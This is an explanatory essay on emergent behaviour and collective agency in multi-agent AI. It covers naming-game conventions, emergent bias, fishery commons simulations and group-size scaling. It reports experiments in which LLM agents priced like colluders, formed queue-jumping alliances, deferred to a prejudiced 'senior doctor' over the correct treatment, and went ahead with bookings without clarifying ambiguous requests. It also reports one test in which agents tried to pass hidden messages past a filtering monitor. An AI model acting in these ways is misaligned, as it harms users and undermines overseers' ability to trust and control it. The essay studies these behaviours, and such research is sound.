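# Emergent behaviour in multi-agent AI systems and the conditions for collective agency

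## What do emergence and collective agency mean?

A multi-agent system consists of several agents, such as programs, robots or language models, that act in a shared environment and affect one another. Examples include trading algorithms on one exchange and a dozen copies of a language model that divide a programming job among themselves. Researchers have watched such groups settle on conventions, raise prices together and build structures, although nobody had programmed the group to do so. They usually call this behaviour "emergent", and some also ask whether the group itself has become an agent, with goals and abilities that differ from those of its members.

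Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warned that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. If a group can have a goal that none of its members has, testing the members separately will not reveal it. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, complain that most claims of emergence are informal, so nobody can compare or properly dispute them. Such claims are hard to check partly because people use the same few words for different things.

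### Agents

Definitions of "agent" in AI range from very loose to fairly strict. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) collects several, including a 1995 textbook definition of an agent as anything that senses its environment and acts on it. By this definition, a thermostat is an agent. The definition is adequate for the members of a multi-agent system, which may be quite simple programs, but it doesn't help us decide whether a group is an agent, because practically any group of programs that sense and act will also sense and act as a group.

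Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent more strictly, as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit is an agent in this sense, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that blocks a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe got wider.

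Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. The probability that the cheese is on the right then drops to 0.1, and the mouse learns of the change. The mouse is an agent in this sense if it switches to the left. If it still goes right, it was going right out of habit, and the habit happened to suit the original odds.

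The thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if the heater were rewired to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They take the same view of most programs that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts and the finished program usually does not. The same ambiguity arises with groups. A group may adapt through its members' current interactions, or something outside it, such as a designer, a training run or natural selection, may have adapted it beforehand.

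### Weak emergence

An emergent behaviour is a group behaviour that arises from interaction and that no member shows alone. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Bedau sorts kinds of emergence by strength. "Nominal" emergence only requires a property that a whole can have and its parts cannot, such as the fluidity of a cup of water, which a single molecule lacks. This definition includes even obvious cases. A circle qualifies because single points have no shape, although its shape follows directly from the points all being the same distance from a centre. "Strong" emergence requires the whole to have causal powers that its parts do not explain even in principle. Bedau finds no evidence that this plays any role in contemporary science.

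He places weak emergence between the two. In weak emergence, a property of the whole follows from the parts and their interactions "but only by simulation", so the only way to find out what results is to step through the interactions.

Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, expands wildly and throws off fragments. The rules determine whether it grows for ever, but the only way to find out is to run the game. After 1,103 steps the pattern stops growing and leaves stable debris in an area of 51 by 109 cells. By contrast, if the rule were that every cell is alive at the next step whatever its neighbours do, one could give the state after a million steps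 without running anything. Bedau argues that even an unimaginably fast calculator would have to go through the steps of the Game of Life, so the difference is not due to human limits.

This sense of emergence fits AI systems best. It requires no new forces, and it explains why someone could have every agent's complete code and still need to run the agents together to learn what they will do.

Much of what groups achieve is not emergent even in this modest sense. If ten programs each sort a hundred letters, the group has sorted a thousand, however the programs are arranged. Hammond and colleagues call such cases "mere accumulations". Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* draws the same distinction with two examples. The average salary of a group of graduates is not emergent, because each graduate has a salary. The slope of a sand pile may be emergent, because a grain has no slope and the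 pile's slope depends on how the grains lie. Wimsatt's *Aggregativity* states the general idea that an emergent property depends on how the parts are organised.

The distinction is harder to apply in practice. Suppose a person splits a task between two models, neither of which would complete it alone, and then joins the results. Hammond and colleagues class this kind of case as accumulation in one chapter, and in another they use it as the simplest example of a group with a capability that no member has. Both descriptions are partly right, because the combination does what neither model does, but the person supplied the organisation.

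### A skill, a pattern or an agent

Even when accumulation is excluded, researchers use "emergent" for three different things. Some mean a skill that a single agent learns because others are present. Simulated agents have learned to use tools, move in new ways and communicate when they trained alongside others. Hammond and colleagues attribute these skills to selection pressure from other agents and distinguish them from properties of the group.

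Others mean a pattern across a group, such as a norm or a common price level. Such a pattern need not have a purpose. For example, the glider in the Game of Life is a configuration of five living cells that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. It never steers, though on a screen it looks like a small animal going somewhere, and it is destroyed if it meets one of the configurations known as "eaters".

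In the remaining sense, the group is itself an agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define this collective agency by behaviour in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. On their definition, a group has it when one can predict what the group does by treating its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal. They contrast a well-synchronised team with a random assortment of individuals who each act independently. Many philosophers require more, such as shared intentions among the members.

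A definition of agency based on prediction has to exclude trivial cases. Any system can be described as pursuing a goal under which all outcomes are equally good, and this description can never be wrong because it predicts nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings. As a working definition, then, a group has collective agency if it pursues a goal and adjusts its actions when circumstances change.

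(The "emergent abilities" of large language models, claims about which Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) examine in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, are a different matter, since there the word usually means that a larger model can do something that smaller ones cannot.)

### The termite colony

Hammond and colleagues take their standard example from biology. They write that it might be unreasonable to say a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but that this goal may predict the colony's behaviour very well. Biologists have studied both parts of this claim.

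In *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024) put small groups of termite workers on a disk of damp clay with loose pellets and two small clay pillars, and filmed where they picked up and dropped the pellets. The termites picked up pellets all over the disk but dropped them mostly on the tips of the pillars and along the edge of the disk. The tips were both high and sharply curved. To separate the two, the researchers tried a thin wall whose top was the same height throughout but most curved at its two ends. In 7 of 11 trials, the deposits gathered at the ends. Curvature could not explain the deposits along the edge of the disk, which was almost smooth, but evaporation could explain both patterns. Water evaporates fastest where the surface of damp clay curves sharply and where damp ground meets dry.

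The rule that fits these results is roughly "drop the pellet where the ground is drying fastest". Each pellet changes the surface, which changes where the next termite will drop one. Biologists call this kind of coordination through the work itself "stigmergy". Nothing in the rule refers to a mound. The rule is probably incomplete, since the experiments covered only the beginnings of building in a small dish. *Termite mound architecture and climate control* (Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues, 2025) lists other influences, from vibrations to the density of other termites, but a termite encounters these locally too.

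A termite colony can have millions of members. Studies reviewed by Karibi-Botoye and colleagues found that the temperature inside the nest varies by at most about 4°C over a day, while the air outside varies by up to 20°C. Colonies also repair their mounds. In a termite bait trial reported in *Elimination of Coptotermes lacteus (Froggatt)*, researchers drilled holes into mounds and found every hole closed seven days later.

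*How the thermal environment shapes the structure of termite mounds* (Fagundes, Ordonez and Yaghoobian, 2020) gives the best demonstration that a goal can predict a colony's work. It assumes that the best mound is the one that keeps the underground nest coolest, and uses a search algorithm to try out shapes without simulating any termites. Under strong sun, the winning shapes were tall, with side channels inside and a spire that leaned towards the sun at an angle close to the sun's average distance from the vertical. Real mounds of the modelled species lean in the same way, by about 19 degrees in northern Namibia. The model therefore reproduced the main features of the mounds from a goal that presumably no termite has. The result also depended on the constraints, since the predicted lean was 27 degrees when the internal air channels were left out.

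The goal and the local rule do not compete. The rim of a fresh hole is probably just the sort of sharp, drying edge at which termites drop pellets, so the rule may well produce the repair that the goal predicts. Weak emergence would lead one to expect exactly this. What remains doubtful is whether the colony passes the stricter test of Kenton and colleagues. Its mound varies with the site, but natural selection may have done most of the adapting, as the designers did for the thermostat. (These studies also deal with several different species, so the picture of "the colony" here is a composite.)

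### Capabilities and goals

Hammond and colleagues divide emergent agency into emergent capabilities and emergent goals. An emergent capability is something a group can do that no member can do alone, such as building a mound. An emergent goal is one that helps predict what the group does, even though no member has it. This use of "goal" follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that one should ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

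A group of agents can gain a new capability without gaining a new goal, and the reverse. Hammond and colleagues support this with the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that an agent's capabilities and goals are independent. Suppose a chemist links a program that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. Together they can design, test and improve a compound, which none of them can do alone. The combined system has a new capability but no new goal, because its aim is still the chemist's.

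The bait trial also gives an example of a goal without the matching capability. After a second round of drilling, the weather turned cold and wet, and a week later the repairs were on average incomplete, though termites were working on every hole. The goal of an intact mound predicted what a colony was attempting even where it fell short. A colony too small ever to finish a mound would be a purer case.

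Hammond and colleagues give a hypothetical AI example of an emergent goal, in which moderation bots on a social network, each set only to raise engagement or to filter out unwanted content, might together push users' political views in one direction. A real and much simpler system shows both an emergent goal and an emergent capability. In an actor-critic algorithm, a common design for programs that learn from a numerical reward, the actor chooses whatever the critic rates highly, and the critic is trained only to predict the reward accurately. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that neither is maximising the reward, yet the pair seems to pursue it. The pair can also learn to plan far ahead, although the actor alone is short-sighted and the critic is passive.

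Emergent capabilities and emergent goals require different tests. To find an emergent capability, a tester gives the group a task that every member fails alone. To find an emergent goal, the tester changes the circumstances and watches whether the group reaches the same result by another route. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced agents such as language models, and they called their discussion quite speculative.

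### Intelligence and coordination

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, whether or not the group is an agent. Hammond and colleagues mention collective intelligence and higher-level agency close together, while Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish them, which I think is right.

A group's ability to solve problems is separate from its agency. When many people guess a weight, the average is often closer than most of the individual guesses, but the crowd has no goal, and the average may be simple accumulation. A committee can pursue one aim for years by methods that don't work, so it is a fairly good agent even though it solves problems poorly.

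Coordination is a separate concept. Agents coordinate when they fit their actions to one another's, which they can do without sharing a goal. Drivers who all keep to the right, for example, coordinate extremely well while heading to different places. The members of a collective agent don't have to share a goal either. Jørgensen and colleagues include a market of buyers and sellers among the groups that people might intuitively see as one agent. Game theorists model which coalitions will form and what they can obtain, but these models don't determine whether a coalition is an agent.

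Jørgensen and colleagues remark that most work on emergence in multi-agent AI identifies specific behaviours rather than general conditions for collective agency. A researcher might find a convention in one group and a price agreement in another. From these findings alone, the researcher would not know what to measure in a new group, or which result would show that the group is not an agent. What else is needed for a general account of when a group is an agent?

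## Which emergent behaviours have been reported?

Researchers reported emergent behaviour among robots and simulated agents well before language models could act in groups. The robots in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) climb over the structure they are building and add bricks to it. They send one another no messages. Each follows fixed local rules and reacts to the bricks it finds, so they coordinate through the structure itself, as termites do. The group produces the finished structure without any robot directing the others. Unlike a termite mound, though, the structure meets a goal set by a user, who supplies the design in advance. Software then derives local rules that will produce the structure.

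*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated agents that learned to play hide-and-seek. Their reward depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders, not on whether they used the objects around them. Over many games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. The emergent behaviour was a skill, tool use, which each agent learned because its opponents kept improving.

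In the experiments below on groups of language models, training ends before the agents interact, so nothing they do changes the underlying model. They affect one another only through the text in their prompts.

### How a group settles on a name

Researchers have studied conventions more closely than any other emergent behaviour in such groups. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used the "naming game", in which two players try to pick the same name and any name will do (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025). A typical group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

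At each step, the program drew two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's pick. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed both players' picks and the points from its last five games, and this memory was empty at the start. The program also shuffled the list of letters every time so that its order would not consistently favour any letter.

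The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a population or a change of partners. No points depended on what the other 22 agents did, so each agent had a reason to match its partner but no other agent.

Most early games failed, as expected when two players guess among ten letters. Several letters were then about equally popular for a while, until one became more common and replaced the others. With three of the four models, the whole group used a single letter by about round 15, where a round is roughly one pass through the population. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

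A convention is emergent in the sense that it is a pattern across a group, so a lone agent can't have one even if it prefers a particular letter.

### A bias that no agent shows at first

Some letters won far more often than others, even though the letters were interchangeable and each should have won about equally often. When the whole alphabet was available, groups settled on "A" because single agents strongly preferred it. But groups also favoured certain letters when their individual members seemed to have no preference.

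To find out why, Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to two letters, Q and M. Each model picked the two about equally often over thousands of trials when its memory was empty. The researchers then ran 40 groups per model. The table gives the number of groups that settled on M and the results of a second experiment, in which some agents tried to overturn an existing convention.

| Model | Groups that settled on M (of 40) | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
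|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The result for Claude is weak, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the Llama results.

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 game by game. In the first game, an agent chose the letter M over Q with probability 0.508, close to even. After that, an agent that had matched its partner almost always kept its letter, and one that had failed to match almost always switched. Neither habit favoured either letter, and the overall probability of M was still near a half in the second game, at 0.487. It rose to 0.563 in the third.

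The difference came from how the model responded to particular histories. An agent that played M against Q, switched, and then played Q against M had failed twice, and it picked M next with probability 0.848. With the letters swapped, so that the agent played Q against M and then M against Q, it picked Q next with probability 0.451. The two probabilities would be equal if the model were indifferent between the letters. Once M has a small lead, agents meet it more often in successful games, which makes them keep it, and the lead grows.

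So "no individual bias" has a narrow meaning here. It means that an agent without a history shows no preference. The leaning towards M was in the model all along, in its responses to certain histories, and a tester who merely asked a fresh copy to pick a letter would have missed it. The interaction supplied those histories and then amplified the result. The bias is still emergent by the definition used so far, but it did not come from nowhere. (It isn't a by-product of the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant either, since a version of Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning also developed a bias.)

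### Overturning a convention

In the second experiment, every agent began with a memory full of successful games on one letter. The researchers added a "committed minority" of agents that always played the other letter. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent games succeeded on the other letter.

The group stayed in a mixed state until the number of committed agents passed a threshold, and then everyone switched. Experiments with people, which Ashery and colleagues cite for comparison, support a threshold of about 25%. The threshold varied much more among language models. A single committed agent among 48 was enough to move a Llama 3 group from Q to M, while a Llama 2 group kept to M until two thirds of its members were committed to Q.

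The zero in the table is for Llama 3.1 groups that started with full agreement on Q. They drifted to M on their own, so Q was hardly a convention for them. The thresholds are rough because they come from ten runs per experiment, and only three for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory. As one would expect, the letter that groups preferred was also harder to dislodge, except with Claude, where the two letters were equally robust.

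### What changes with the size of the group

An experiment with 24 agents doesn't show how 6 or 6,000 would behave. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) kept the rules of the naming game and varied the number of agents. They used eleven pairs of words more sensitive than letters, such as "straight" and "gay", and tested four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen family.

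Running thousands of live models would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated the largest groups. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. The researchers presented each state to the model, recorded the probability of each word, and used these probabilities to run the simulations. In tests, the simulations agreed closely with runs of the actual models. This method seems reasonable here because an agent has only its memory to base its choice on.

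Interaction in groups of 24 strengthened, created or reversed the agents' preferences, depending on the word pair. With "American" and "Mexican", groups chose the word that single agents already favoured, but more consistently. With "White" and "African", groups developed a preference where single agents had none. With "straight" and "gay", groups settled on the word that their members had initially disfavoured. Results also differed between models. Single agents of all four models behaved almost identically with "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

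Larger groups were more predictable. In GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% at the smallest of four sizes to nearly 100% at the largest. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group chance averages out and the slight bias in the agents' responses determines the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". The reversal for "straight" and "gay" in Llama appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with four agents would have suggested the wrong outcome for larger groups.

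For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents in memory state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term counts the agents that leave state k, and the double sum counts those that arrive. Full agreement on either word is a fixed point, a state in which nothing changes, and it is stable if small disturbances die out. For most combinations of model and words, either only agreement on the preferred word was stable, or agreement on each word was stable and the starting conditions led to the preferred one. The equation also accounts for why large Llama groups often failed to agree on "less" or "more", since neither agreement was stable in that case.

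This makes the convention a fairly mild case of weak emergence. The outcome can't be predicted from an agent's first choice alone, but anyone with the full table of 1,365 responses could calculate it for a large group without following any individual agent. Nobody can take a similar shortcut for the R pentomino in the Game of Life.

### A thousand agents without a reward

In August 2026 the press reported that 1,000 AI agents had started to agree without anyone telling them to. The reports were based on *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), a preprint since published in *Science Advances*. The study did not even reward agents for matching a partner.

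The agents started out evenly divided between two options with the meaningless names "k" and "z". One agent at a time saw a list of all the others, described as its friends, with the option each supported. The prompt asked which option the agent wanted to support and did not tell it to agree with anyone. The agent had no memory of earlier turns. The researchers swapped the two names at random during each run so that a bias toward one letter could not decide the outcome.

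In groups of 50 agents, with about ten turns per agent, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not reach it in any run.

A simple curve describes most of the models. Let m be the difference between the numbers of supporters of the two options, divided by the size of the group. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then roughly

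P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the "majority force", measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 agents support k, so that m = 0.2. With β = 0, an agent chooses at random. With β = 1, it picks k with probability 0.60, which reproduces the existing split, so the majority doesn't grow. With β = 3.75, the value the researchers used as a comparison for GPT-4 Turbo, the probability is 0.82 and the majority grows quickly. The same formula appears in a physics model of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. The curve fits nine of the ten models. The exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went slightly against small majorities.

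Full agreement requires β to be above 1, because at β = 1 some agents still dissent. When everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one only if β is greater than half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. This condition is a rough version of the threshold the researchers derive.

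For most models β also falls as the list of friends gets longer, so at some size the group can no longer agree in a reasonable time. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. In one run the researchers let 150 Llama 3 agents split up whenever they disagreed, and the groups kept splitting until they were small enough to stay together.

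The critical size rose steeply with a model's score on a standard multiple-choice exam. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so current models may well agree in much larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues compare the sizes with "Dunbar's number", the debated estimate that people can maintain stable relationships with only about 150 to 300 others. The comparison is loose, since the agents had no relationships to maintain and only read a list. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that "a basic ingredient is in place" but not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

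This is also a group-level pattern, but it resembles the members' individual behaviour more closely than the naming-game bias does. Each agent tends to follow the majority, so the group ends up unanimous. The limit on group size is less obvious.

The limit is compatible with Flint and colleagues' finding that large groups became more predictable, because the two studies measured different things. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether a group agrees at all, and deliberately removed any preference between the options. Flint and colleagues looked at which option won, and most of their groups did agree. Their agents also met one partner at a time, so an agent's prompt was not longer in a group of 10,000 than in a group of ten.

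The opinions agents reach also depend on which agents interact. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, placed agents in networks and had neighbours debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts are replaced. Opinions converged more easily when agents with different views were often neighbours. When agents were mostly linked to others who agreed with them, the camps could persist. The results also depended on the model and on the relative sizes of the camps. Agents can influence conventions among people too. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents changed the conventions that human groups formed, through many small adaptations.

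### Sharing a lake

In the naming game, what is good for a pair of agents is good for the whole group. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where individual and group interests can conflict. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then learn what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently.

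Starting from a full lake, the five agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If they take 60, the remaining 40 tons grow back to only 80, and the next month's safe catch is 40. Each agent's reward was the amount it caught. The researchers explained these rules in instructions worded to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, used the same arithmetic.

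Most groups ruined the resource, many of them in the first month. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs in each of the three scenarios. GPT-4o did best, with groups that lasted the full twelve months in 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7, GPT-4 Turbo with 6, the largest Qwen model with 3 and GPT-4 with 1. No other model in the main comparison succeeded in any run.

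Allowing the agents to communicate reduced overuse by 21%, and most of what they said to each other was negotiation. The agents also did better when given a hint about consequences, which Piatti and colleagues call "universalization", after the moral idea of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the hint's wording, which tells an agent that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. That amount is the sustainable catch, so some of the improvement may come from giving the agents a number they had failed to work out, rather than from moral reasoning.

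When a group did last, its agents kept to an emergent norm about how much to take. But this restraint was also in each agent's interest, since even a selfish fisherman who plans twelve months ahead wants fish next year. These results are from 2024, and the models are long out of date. Later work studies the rules that groups might live under. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines agents that govern themselves in the same kind of simulation, and the follow-ups it cites deal with elected leaders, sanctions and reputation.

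### Prices and alliances

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains the widest collection of reported behaviours. The machine-learning conference ICML lists it as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. The paper describes fifteen small experiments on what can go wrong in groups of agents and concludes that such failures are frequent. The strength of the evidence varies a lot between experiments.

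In the pricing experiment, three sellers offered the same product, which cost each of them 10 to make. In each of ten rounds, they named a price and sent one another a short message. The seller with the lowest price made the whole sale, and tied sellers shared it. The sellers' instructions were to maximise their total profit, with no mention of coordinating. If all three charge 15, each earns about 1.67. A seller who drops to 14 earns 4 in that round, so competition should push the price down towards 10.

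Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or above. This happened in 1 of 5 runs with the basic prompt, in 0 of 5 with added advice to value long-term returns, and in 3 of 5 with both that advice and a patient, reward-seeking personality. The researchers suspect that the personality mattered. It may have, but the difference between the last two sets could also be due to chance, since three collusive runs divided at random between two sets of five would all land in the same set one time in six.

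"Collusion-like" is also the right description because the experiment did not test for everything in the paper's formal definition of collusion. That definition requires joint profits above the competitive level and responses that make it unprofitable for any one seller to undercut the others. The experiment measured only prices and did not check what happened to a seller who undercut. The paper's heading uses the word "tacit", but the sellers could exchange messages, so their agreement may not have been tacit.

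A second experiment produced something like an alliance. Three agents, A, B and C, queued for one computer, and there was enough cheap time for only two to finish. An agent that had just completed a stage could send one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, A promoted C, sometimes explaining that it was "creating an ally", and C often promoted A in return. When promotion was free, A and C tended to finish and B did not. When it cost $80, A and C stopped promoting each other after one exchange. A never promoted B, but B was already next in line, so promoting B would have changed nothing.

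### Conformity and deference

To study conformity, Huang and colleagues set up a small newsroom of AI agents. Seven agents searched popular sources quickly, three checked specialist sources carefully, and one summarised the evidence and gave a verdict. The story was false but had a large audience, while the corrections had a small one. After five rounds, the verdict was wrong in 6 of 10 runs. The study had no version in which the careful agents were the majority, so it is hard to tell how much the wrong verdicts were due to the number of agents on each side and how much to the false sources looking convincing.

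A companion experiment does include that comparison. Analysts and engineers argued over how to fix a faulty phone. The engineers had found the true cause, a software bug, while the analysts relied on customer reviews and favoured the wrong remedy. A moderator, whose prompt gave it an initial preference, made the decision. With three engineers and seven analysts, a moderator that initially favoured the engineers switched to the analysts' side in all 4 runs. With seven engineers and three analysts, a moderator that initially favoured the analysts switched to the engineers' side in 3 of 4 runs. The moderator followed the majority whether it was right or wrong, which is conformity in the proper sense, although the number of runs is very small.

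The result on authority is much clearer. Five agents handled a medical case one after another. The second recommended the treatment in the guidelines, but the third, playing a senior doctor with strong prejudices, recommended a worse one. The fourth checked for errors, and the fifth wrote the final plan. These last two agents chose the correct treatment in all 10 runs when they had no information about the doctor's standing. They chose the wrong one in all 10 when their prompts described the doctor as highly experienced, even though the prompts added that authorities can be mistaken.

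This effect is striking, but it is only loosely connected to the group. The researchers changed the prompts of two agents, and those two agents behaved differently. A single model that read both recommendations and the same description of the doctor might have made the same mistake. In the group, the error also gets past a checker whose job was to catch it.

### When the division of labour fails

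Huang and colleagues also found groups whose members left tasks undone or duplicated each other's work. In one experiment, three agents had five rounds to divide three tasks among themselves, and the project failed if any task was left over. When two of the tasks offered low rewards, the project failed in all 3 runs because agents put off those tasks and waited for another agent to take them. In another experiment, a coordinator divided a market report among three writers. The model that graded the 18 runs found duplicated work in all of them, and duplication increased when the writers could also see the client's original request.

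A different kind of role failure appeared in a simulated warehouse where one agent fetched items and another packed them. Agents earned 10 points for each completed job and lost 0.1 for each idle second. The packer was faster, so it often had nothing to pack. It started fetching items itself in 9 of 10 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed idle and lost points in all 10 runs with GPT-4o mini. The study counts the fetching as a failure to keep to an assigned role, though it might well be seen as helpful. Either way, it is one agent's response to its reward and has little to do with the group.

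One experiment compared GPT-4o working alone with GPT-4o in a team, using ambiguous requests such as a trip to a city whose name several places share. The model asked what the user meant when it worked alone, but in a team that passed work down a line it never asked in any of the four scenarios, and the team went ahead and booked. This is closer than most of the other findings to a behaviour that no member shows alone. However, only the team member's prompt assigned it a role, so the role may explain the difference without any interaction between members.

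The researchers did not find every behaviour they looked for. In a test of secret communication, one agent tried to pass a number to another while a third blocked any message that seemed to contain numbers. The two never succeeded in 10 runs of 10 rounds each. The test used GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards, so the failure is poor evidence about what newer agents could do.

(How far any of these behaviours came from interaction, and not from the prompts or from texts about similar games in the training data, is a separate question. So is whether groups perform tasks better than single agents do.)

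### Did anyone test for a group goal?

These studies measure the share of games that succeed, the level of agreement, the price, how many months a resource lasts and the number of wrong decisions. These measures all describe results, so they don't show whether the group would reach the same result by another route if circumstances changed, which is the test for an emergent goal.

Two of the experiments changed something after a pattern had formed, one of them by introducing a committed minority. This showed how much pressure a convention can take, but not that the group was pursuing a goal, since a ball in a bowl also rolls back when someone pushes it. Nobody changed how the agents' choices were rewarded. If the researchers had begun to reward pairs for choosing different letters, they could have seen whether the group gave up its convention. Even then, the individual agents' pursuit of points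 might have explained the change.

The closest thing to a real test is an experiment by Piatti and colleagues. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a sustainable way of sharing the resource. A fifth agent, which had not seen those months, then joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. If the four were jointly protecting the resource, one would expect them to compensate by taking less themselves or restraining the newcomer.

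The groups sometimes coped with a newcomer. In one run the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back to a sustainable level after discussions with the others. Overall, though, the groups coped poorly. The number that lasted twelve months fell from 8 of 15 in the original experiment to 5 of 15, the average gain fell by almost half, and the catch was shared much less equally.

Even in the successful run, an observer who knew the members' individual aims could have predicted the discussions without treating the four as one agent with its own goal. Each member had its own reason to keep the fish alive and could work out that the newcomer threatened its future catch. None of these experiments found a case where the group's behaviour could be predicted from a group goal but not from the members' own aims.

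## Can a group do what none of its members can?

A team that outscores a single agent has not necessarily shown an emergent capability. The team has usually used several times as much computation, and it may also have included a stronger model or had a search engine that the single agent lacked. A fair test compares the team with its best member, using the same tools and the same total computation, on a task that no member can do alone. Experiments most often neglect to equalise computation, which matters because a single language model given more attempts can solve a problem it failed at first.

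### Five agents against five attempts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a one in five chance of solving each of 100 hard programming problems, and that automatic tests show whether a solution works. With one attempt at each problem, it solves about 20. Five copies of the agent then discuss each problem, submit one joint solution, and solve 60.

The team seems to have tripled the score, but it also ran five agents. If the single agent makes five separate attempts at each problem and submits whichever one passes the tests, it fails only when all five attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The single agent therefore solves about 67 problems, so the team's discussion produced a slightly lower score than independent attempts would have.

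This result assumes that the agent has the tests and that its attempts vary. Without the tests, the agent would not know which of its five solutions to submit, so the extra attempts would help much less. If the agent always solves the same 20 problems and fails the other 80, five attempts still solve only 20, and the team has solved at least 40 problems that its members could not. The average score is 20% whether or not the attempts vary, so a tester has to run the repeated attempts rather than calculate their result from the average.

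The example also shows that whether an agent can solve a problem depends on how many tries it gets. An agent that solves a problem once in 100 tries on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries.

### A measure of collaboration gain

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, want researchers to make this comparison a standard. They define collaboration gain as

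Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

where Φ_M is the team's performance and Φ_S is the best performance a single agent can reach with the same total budget. They interpret a value above 1 as a genuine gain from collaboration. (They also call this "synergy", a word with a stricter meaning in information theory.)

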